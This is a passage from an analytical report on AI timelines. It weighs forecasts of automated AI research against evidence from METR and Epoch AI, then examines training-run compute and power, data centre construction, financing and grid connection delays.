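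| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste has two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs and the other does not. The Epoch index gives December if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the loop, and SAR would come before that.

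The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. All of them depend heavily on Anthropic, and some use the same staff reports, whose accuracy is in doubt. The automation data also come from Anthropic, which used ratings by its own models to estimate in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If the models overrate their own contribution, the extrapolation from these data gives a date that is too early. An error in METR's estimate would affect the dates for research taste and for the full model.

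The February 2027 date is especially fragile. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Those inputs help explain the low figure. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. At that rate, programmers would be about 2.5 times as fast by November. Under Cotra's square-root rule, if methods and compute contribute equally, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires researchers to be nearly six times as fast at everything.

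To produce the new date, the group kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. This is reasonable if the model's structure is sound, but the estimate was so unlikely under the model that the structure may be wrong, in which case the few remaining runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The group has looked for the cause and describes its analysis as highly preliminary. Adding the condition of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026 makes the predicted date later, because the acceleration between May and November is then less steep than in a typical run.

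The group's overall forecast is less extreme than this, with SAR arriving at some point in 2027. Its members also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The expert panel gives about a 20% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, arrives by 2039. A data centre begun on the day of the group's forecast and built as quickly as Stargate Abilene would open in November 2028, after the year in which the group expects SAR.

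The same people had spent most of 2025 moving their dates later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians for AGI, by which they mean AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
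| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland cited corrections to the group's model, and Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published in April 2025. The group had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, although several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of that year.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of SAR before 2029, and the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November, it put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In ten months, Lifland had moved from a median of 2035 to at least a 35% chance before 2028. A change that large requires very strong evidence, unless the January forecast was overconfident. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up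 of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Other explanations for the acceleration

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the later part. On three of the measures, progress had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

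The three measures that showed acceleration were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI cautions that there were too few early results to detect it reliably.

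The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist uses the same history to question METR's interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI agents had sped up research on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect the leading edge of the field to have accelerated twice, to about four times its original pace, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

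This is a serious alternative, and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 partly supports it. METR's 80% is about a different question, namely why progress was still fast in October 2026. But OpenAI kept up its faster pace after 2024 while AI agents could do little research, so a sustained fast pace isn't in itself a sign of automation. METR may have better evidence for the 80%, but Anthropic redacted it. Another sharp acceleration at either company would be much harder to explain by the late arrival of reasoning models.

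Part of the increase may have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found the data fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a jump with no lasting acceleration, but the unreleased models' scores rule that out. With METR's 80%, a rate of 1.63 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.5, still more than Greenblatt had expected.

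Later in November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before developers refine the model. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

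Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The late arrival of reasoning training therefore can't explain the break at OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't capture gains from later training.

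OpenAI's break may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of human research at once, then trained larger models on chips it already had. Such a burst would look steep for a while and then flatten. The steeper line covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a burst from a lasting trend.

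The Epoch index and METR's own capability index show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's proposed explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. For now, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI research in general has sped up, and it doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

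### Whether AI can judge what to research

The loop cannot run without people until AI can choose good research directions as well as carry them out. Time horizons were METR's first attempt to measure progress towards work of this length and difficulty. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons doubled every seven months, a rate that the expert panel's near-term forecasts later matched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people that long.

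Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time as four months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for one that doubles every seven months.

Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed the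 30-minute mark by then.

Longer tasks create another problem because few have answers a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. Models continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own job, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

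These results are hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's fastest forecast. In the typical run behind the February 2027 date, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and such a researcher would presumably design a useful evaluation occasionally. The comparison is imperfect, because designing a useful evaluation differs from choosing experiments to improve a model, and companies have unreleased models that are better than the public ones METR tested.

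METR also found that AI at Anthropic works mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". An assistant that quickly carries out people's ideas can double the pace of progress without coming close to replacing those people. To reach SAR in 2027, models must also learn to choose which ideas to pursue, and developers have no quick, automatic way to grade that skill.

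## How large training runs will become and how fast their data centres are built

A superhuman AI researcher that arrives in 2027 will have to run on chips that companies already own or have on order. Later milestones could use much larger data centres, if developers finish building them in time. Two formulas convert the size of a planned training run into the number of chips and the amount of power it needs. Satellite images and building permits then give a rough date for the first site that could supply both.

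### From chips to compute and power

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × duration

The share is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI uses 30% in one of its own calculations. As an example, take 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the size that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projects for the largest run of late 2027, and use them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

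2.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is 13 times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. Developers have disclosed little since early 2025, so there have probably been larger runs. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the result, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at the lower precision.

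Power needs only three numbers:

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that it needs about 1,700 watts, or 2.4 times as much, when its share of the servers, networking and cooling is included. For newer servers, Epoch AI uses a multiple of 2.5. At 1,700 watts each, 2.5 million H100s would need 4.25 GW.

Nobody would build a 2027 cluster out of H100s, though, and newer chips need less power for the same calculation. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by xAI's successor SpaceXAI, had 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power in late November 2026. That is 845 watts per H100-equivalent, so the 2.5 million in the example run would need 2.1 GW of IT power, or about 3 GW with cooling and losses. Meta plans to open its Hyperion site in Louisiana at the start of 2028, and Epoch AI's projections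 of the site's computing capacity and power imply only about 450 watts per H100-equivalent. With those chips, the example run would need 1.1 GW of IT power, so a forecast of a training run's power demand depends on which chips it assumes.

### How long a run can usefully last

Developers can also get more compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a developer who starts a long run commits to the methods and chips available at the start, while both keep improving.

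Starting a training run earlier gives it more time but commits it to older methods and chips, which limits how long a run should last. In a simple model, methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, and a developer must finish training by a fixed date. A run that starts d years before that date collects useful compute proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4. The best duration is then 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate, within a range of 6 to 14 months.

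On the current trend, training times will reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute can grow only through chips. For it to keep growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, growth from everything except duration would have to rise from about 3.6-fold to fivefold a year.

AI that speeds up research would tighten this limit. If methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best duration would fall below five months, and developers would need nearly twice as many chips to do the same calculation in the shorter time. The model overestimates the disadvantage of committing to old hardware, since Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run.

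### Forecasts of the largest runs

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030, considering four possible limits. For each limit, it made a conservative estimate of the supply, allowed for other companies' share of the power and chips, assumed that a run lasts two to nine months, and calculated how many operations a developer could perform.

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
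|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the pieces of text, image or sound that a model processes. Delay matters because each training step covers one batch of examples, and the next step can't begin until the algorithm has adjusted the weights. More chips let a developer process bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch further barely improves the model.

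Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s using about 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3), so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

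Epoch AI's estimate of power supply now looks much too low. It expected American data centres to have about 30 GW available for AI in 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. By November 2026, the 99 sites it tracks, most of them in the United States, already had 20.4 GW. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If training runs grow fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in 2029, less than four years after Grok 4.

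Most later forecasts give the size of training runs in gigawatts (GW) of power. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI projected that the largest individual runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, and Bengio and colleagues give the same range in the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2024 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected clusters of 5 GW. In July 2025 Anthropic projected training runs of 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, and said that AI in the United States would need 50 GW in total by 2028. Anthropic buys computing capacity and would benefit if the government helped companies build it faster, so its figures deserve an independent check.

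### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI estimates the size of a data centre mainly from its cooling equipment, which is hard to hide. Its researchers identify the chillers in satellite images and compare the result with permits and company statements. Estimates from the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, but they were within a factor of 1.5 of other estimates where the researchers had them. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first clearing of land, and by default assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete.

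Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first on 6 November with 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 overtook it within weeks. To convert IT power to facility power, Epoch AI normally multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. Stargate Abilene therefore has 824 MW of IT power and 1.2 GW of facility power. All 99 sites together have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. The sites' average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

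Sites in Epoch AI's 2025 hub take between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, though some of those dates were still forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW by July 2026, which can be checked against its later data. The last column below applies the usual ratios and gives a range where it isn't obvious which ratio fits.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power since reached | Facility power |
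|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW in March 2026 | 1.1 GW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW in June 2026 | 1.3 GW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 MW in November 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW in November 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW by November 2026 | 1.2 GW |

Three of the five sites have passed 1 GW, at least two of them later than forecast. The other two probably have not, but Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so they may have. In every case where the forecast is known to have been wrong, the site was late. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, has also been delayed. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish it by September 2027, but a year later the expected date was the second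 quarter of 2028.

Abandoned plans matter more than delays of several months, which are small next to the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only about 25% of the planned total would ever be in use. This is a good reason to ignore most announcements of gigawatt campuses, but it doesn't apply directly to Epoch AI's list, which includes a planned site only when construction has started and completion is reasonably likely.

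Few sites outside the United States come close to the record. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia as having 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger already had about 150 MW of IT power in February 2026, or 12% of what Colossus 2 has now, so less efficient chips explain part of the gap. OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE is the site most likely to catch up. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. But Epoch AI mainly covers the United States, and could be missing a very large site elsewhere.

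### When one site will reach 5 GW

Since mid-2024, the IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity grows faster because each generation of chips performs more calculations per watt. Capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that the record sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year.

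The records for computing capacity and power may both now stall for most of a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that no site would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 has grown since then, from the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected in June for July to 1.475 million in November, almost exactly on trend. In the June projections, a Google DeepMind site called Goodnight sets the next record of 2 million in October 2027, and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa reaches 3.5 million a month later. For power, Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW by February 2027 and no site to pass that until Hyperion does in January 2028.

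If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, it will probably come before any single site is much larger than Colossus 2. A developer could still train a model across several sites. Epoch AI says this is uncommon, although companies have demonstrated it on a smaller scale. However, a single run may not use all of the largest site. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI.

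The trend reaches 5 GW in July 2028, because going from 1,246 MW to 5,000 MW takes almost exactly two doublings, or 20 months. Epoch AI's fitted line, which uses six earlier records, passes 5,000 MW in mid-June 2028. But the sites that developers are building for 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. The largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW in May 2028. When Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to the past and planned records together, power doubled only every 20 months after the bend. Extending that slower growth from Fairwater moves the 5 GW date to 2030.

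| Growth of the record | 5 GW of IT power | 5 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months | June 2028 | February 2028 |
| Doubles every 20 months, starting from Fairwater in May 2028 | April 2030 | about September 2029 |

The second column of dates uses the average ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.3, so 5 GW of facility power corresponds to 3.85 GW of IT power. Changing the definition moves the date by four to eight months. Whether the slowdown is real makes a larger difference, of well over a year.

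Epoch AI treats the slower trend as weak evidence because it depends on five sites that aren't fully built yet. The faster trend isn't much better supported. It uses six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes within their margins of error, annual growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold. A site missing from the list could also keep the faster trend going. Data Center World reports that OpenAI is to lease all of Ports-Pike, a campus SoftBank plans in Ohio, which would have 4.25 GW in its first stage and may eventually reach 10 GW.

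But the slower line is more plausible for 2028 because it is based on projects under construction. Few companies could start a 5 GW site in 2027 and finish it by mid-2028, because the slowest sites in the hub take more than three years to reach their first gigawatt. Money is also an obstacle, since a 5 GW site would cost $220 billion at the hub's typical $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Anthropic forecasts a 2 GW training run in 2027. One site could power it if the figure means facility power, because Colossus 2 should have about 2.1 GW by then, but a single developer would need the whole site. The forecast of a 5 GW run in 2028 looks too early unless developers link several campuses, since Fairwater Wisconsin would supply only about 3.2 GW of facility power at the usual ratio. The 2030 forecast of 4 to 16 GW is easier to meet. Even on the slower trend, the largest site would have more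 than 5 GW of IT power by mid-2030. On the faster trend, it would have about 27 GW and cost over a trillion dollars.

Anthropic's total of 50 GW for the United States is harder to check, because some sites have not been found in satellite images. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it tracked held 44% of the world's AI compute. It also calculates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW worldwide, and sales have grown rapidly since. An American total of 50 GW by the end of 2028 therefore looks achievable, and considerably easier than a single 5 GW run. However, Epoch AI earlier projected at most 30 GW in the United States by late 2027, which is some reason for caution. Companies also still have to connect these sites to a power supply and win local support.

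### Why larger projects take longer

The slowdown in planned sites fits an argument that Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made for Epoch AI in 2025. They argue that building a thousand times as much compute at once would be a huge gamble, because investors don't know how much money a larger model will make. Investors therefore prefer to pay for perhaps ten times as much, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step. The pace of growth depends on how long each step takes.

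Larger increases in scale take longer because they require slower kinds of construction. Edelman and Ho define a project's lead time as the delay between planning it and deploying the result, and they estimate the lead time for each scale of investment.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
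| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A developer who needs a few thousand chips can reserve them from a cloud company within days. One who needs tens of thousands has to negotiate a purchase and wait for delivery. Hundreds of thousands of chips need a new building, and far larger orders exceed what existing chip factories can make. The equipment for upgrading a factory takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and reducing the number of faulty chips takes more time.

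Edelman and Ho estimate from the table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Their example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. If lead times lengthen as estimated, the date moves to about 2035, because the delay at each stage adds to the delays before it.

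The argument concerns a company's whole stock of chips. A developer can keep enlarging its training runs for a while by diverting chips from other uses, which Edelman and Ho thought could sustain fivefold growth for another one or two years. They acknowledged that their estimate of the delay was rough, suggested at one point that the effect could be half as large, and cited xAI's first Colossus cluster as a sign that determined companies can build much faster.

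### Whether growth has slowed

The leading developers have shown no sign of slowing down so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosures that its data centre capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold in Edelman and Ho's example, and Anthropic's was growing fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

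This is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because these companies have mostly rented chips that others had already planned to install. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. For a time, they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, without waiting for new factories. If they had 20% of world compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

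The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The drop is weak evidence about lead times, because 2023 was an unusual year in which companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the change statistically insignificant and thinks buyers may be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

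Large sites have also taken about as long as the table suggests, and at least one, Hyperion, is moving faster than Edelman and Ho expected. They cited it as an example of a four- to five-year lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to exceed 1.6 GW of IT power during 2028.

The clearest sign of a physical limit comes from Microsoft, which invested about $45 billion in the quarter to September 2026 instead of the $50 billion it had planned. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the technology companies' results, attributes the shortfall to outside suppliers delivering computing facilities late. Microsoft had the money and the customers but lacked finished buildings with working chips. One company's bad quarter doesn't establish a trend, but Edelman and Ho predicted this kind of delay.

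Overall spending kept rising anyway. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and close to the estimated cost of a 5 GW site. The four companies expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026. The top of that range is slightly lower than in their July forecast.

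### Whether companies can keep paying

The four companies' combined capital spending now exceeds the cash from their operations. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that, for these companies and Oracle, capital spending had grown about 70% a year since 2023 and cash from operations 23%. It predicted that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the results for that quarter fit the prediction. By 王's figures, free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, a total of about −$26 billion. Some of the shortfall had causes other than capital spending, including a $5.2 billion European fine that Alphabet paid.

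Companies with negative cash flow can keep building if investors cover the difference. Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. All five companies in Epoch AI's comparison were still profitable in June, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it operates. But investors have become less patient. Alphabet's share price fell more than 12% after its October results, although its cloud revenue had doubled.

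AI developers have less cash than these companies and depend more on loans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy racks of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that protected debt carries 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also last in line to be repaid.

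A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power for Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if the tenant stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but The Information, reporting on a discussion with executives of three smaller cloud companies, says capital is replacing compute as the main bottleneck. Both may be right about different borrowers. Anthropic's revenue passed $47 billion a year by May 2026 and it has two very large suppliers willing to share the risk, while smaller companies have neither advantage.

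For the next year or two, Epoch AI's view is better supported, since the loans exist and the lenders release the money as the equipment arrives. It is less convincing for the end of the decade. Broadcom and Google are acting as guarantors for buyers of their own chips, so a fall in demand for AI would cut their income just when they had to cover those buyers' defaults. The sums also become much larger. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers have used up the spare capacity, quadrupling their compute every year would require the industry to more than double its investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The economy could pay for that only if AI were already making it grow much faster.

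Chip factories limit how fast compute can grow, and money can't remove that limit quickly. If Edelman and Ho are right that a new factory takes four to five years from decision to production in quantity, one that a company decides on at the end of 2026 will reach that point around 2031, after the Metaculus median date for AGI. Until then, the supply of chips depends on factories that already exist or are under construction, and on how much companies can upgrade them. Slower growth in compute could also delay AGI.

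## Electricity, permits and public consent

A company with enough money and chips still needs electricity, and in parts of the United States, connecting a data centre to the grid now takes longer than building it. *Thinking fast, building slow*, a study of the American grid by the insurer Allianz, puts construction at under two years and connection at up to seven in congested areas such as Northern Virginia. Many developers have responded by generating their own electricity. How soon enough power is ready depends largely on how well that works and on whether local voters let them build.

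### From land purchase to full power

The developer of a one-gigawatt site can start most of the work as soon as it has the land. It applies to the county for zoning approval, asks the grid operator for a connection and orders equipment with long delivery times. If it wants its own generators, it also needs an air permit and usually a gas pipeline. A full federal environmental review applies mainly to projects that need federal land, money or permits, so on private land the air permit is often the main environmental hurdle.

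The times below come from Allianz, Epoch AI, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

| Step | Time | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Depends on the county and on local opposition | Grid study, equipment orders |
| Air permit for on-site gas | Often a year or more | Grid study, pipeline, data centre construction |
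| Gas pipeline | 19 months for a 13-mile line in Louisiana | Air permit, construction |
| New gas turbines | Next factory slots after 2030 | All other steps |
| Transformers and other grid equipment | Several years | All other steps |
| Data centre construction | 1 to 3.6 years to the first gigawatt | Grid connection |
| Grid connection for the data centre | Up to seven years | Construction |
| New power plant on the grid | Five years from request to operation | All other steps |

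Because the steps overlap, the slowest one determines when a site reaches full power. Suppose a developer buys land at the end of 2026, and the air permit takes one year, the pipeline 19 months and the buildings two years. The site could reach full power around the end of 2028 if the generators arrive in time, or closer to the end of 2031 if it has to wait for a new power plant to join the grid. The Metaculus median for AGI, November 2030, falls between those dates, and the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, 2027, is earlier than both.

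The steps can delay one another. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, describe a circular problem. Lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer a schedule until it has paid equipment deposits with money it hasn't yet borrowed.

Colossus 2 avoided most of this. In July 2025 an affiliate of xAI bought a former power station site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state border from the data centre in Memphis. Mississippi treated the gas turbines there as temporary, which let the company run them for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The data centre had passed 1 GW of facility power by June, 11 months after the land purchase. Opponents are challenging the temporary turbines' exemption in federal court.

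Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had a much harder time. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two sets of gas turbines, each with emissions just below 250 tons a year, the federal threshold for a lengthy review. The state received 7,155 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceeding, and the contractual date for the gas pipeline passed before the project had an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in spring 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the first application.

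### Why grid connections take years

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains how new power plants and users get connected to the grid. The grid operator simulates the network at peak demand with the new plant or user added. If any line or transformer would overload, the operator works out which upgrades are necessary and what they would cost. An applicant who accepts the cost then receives another study and quote, for the physical connection. The utility starts building the upgrades only after the applicant signs an agreement.

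The median time from a power plant's request for a grid connection to a signed agreement was 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. The whole wait, from request to opening, was 55 months that year, up from less than 20 in 2005. Osmonbekov cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure of five years for plants that opened in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide to delays for data centres, which wait in a separate queue with a similar process. But a data centre may also have to wait for new power plants if its region has no electricity to spare.

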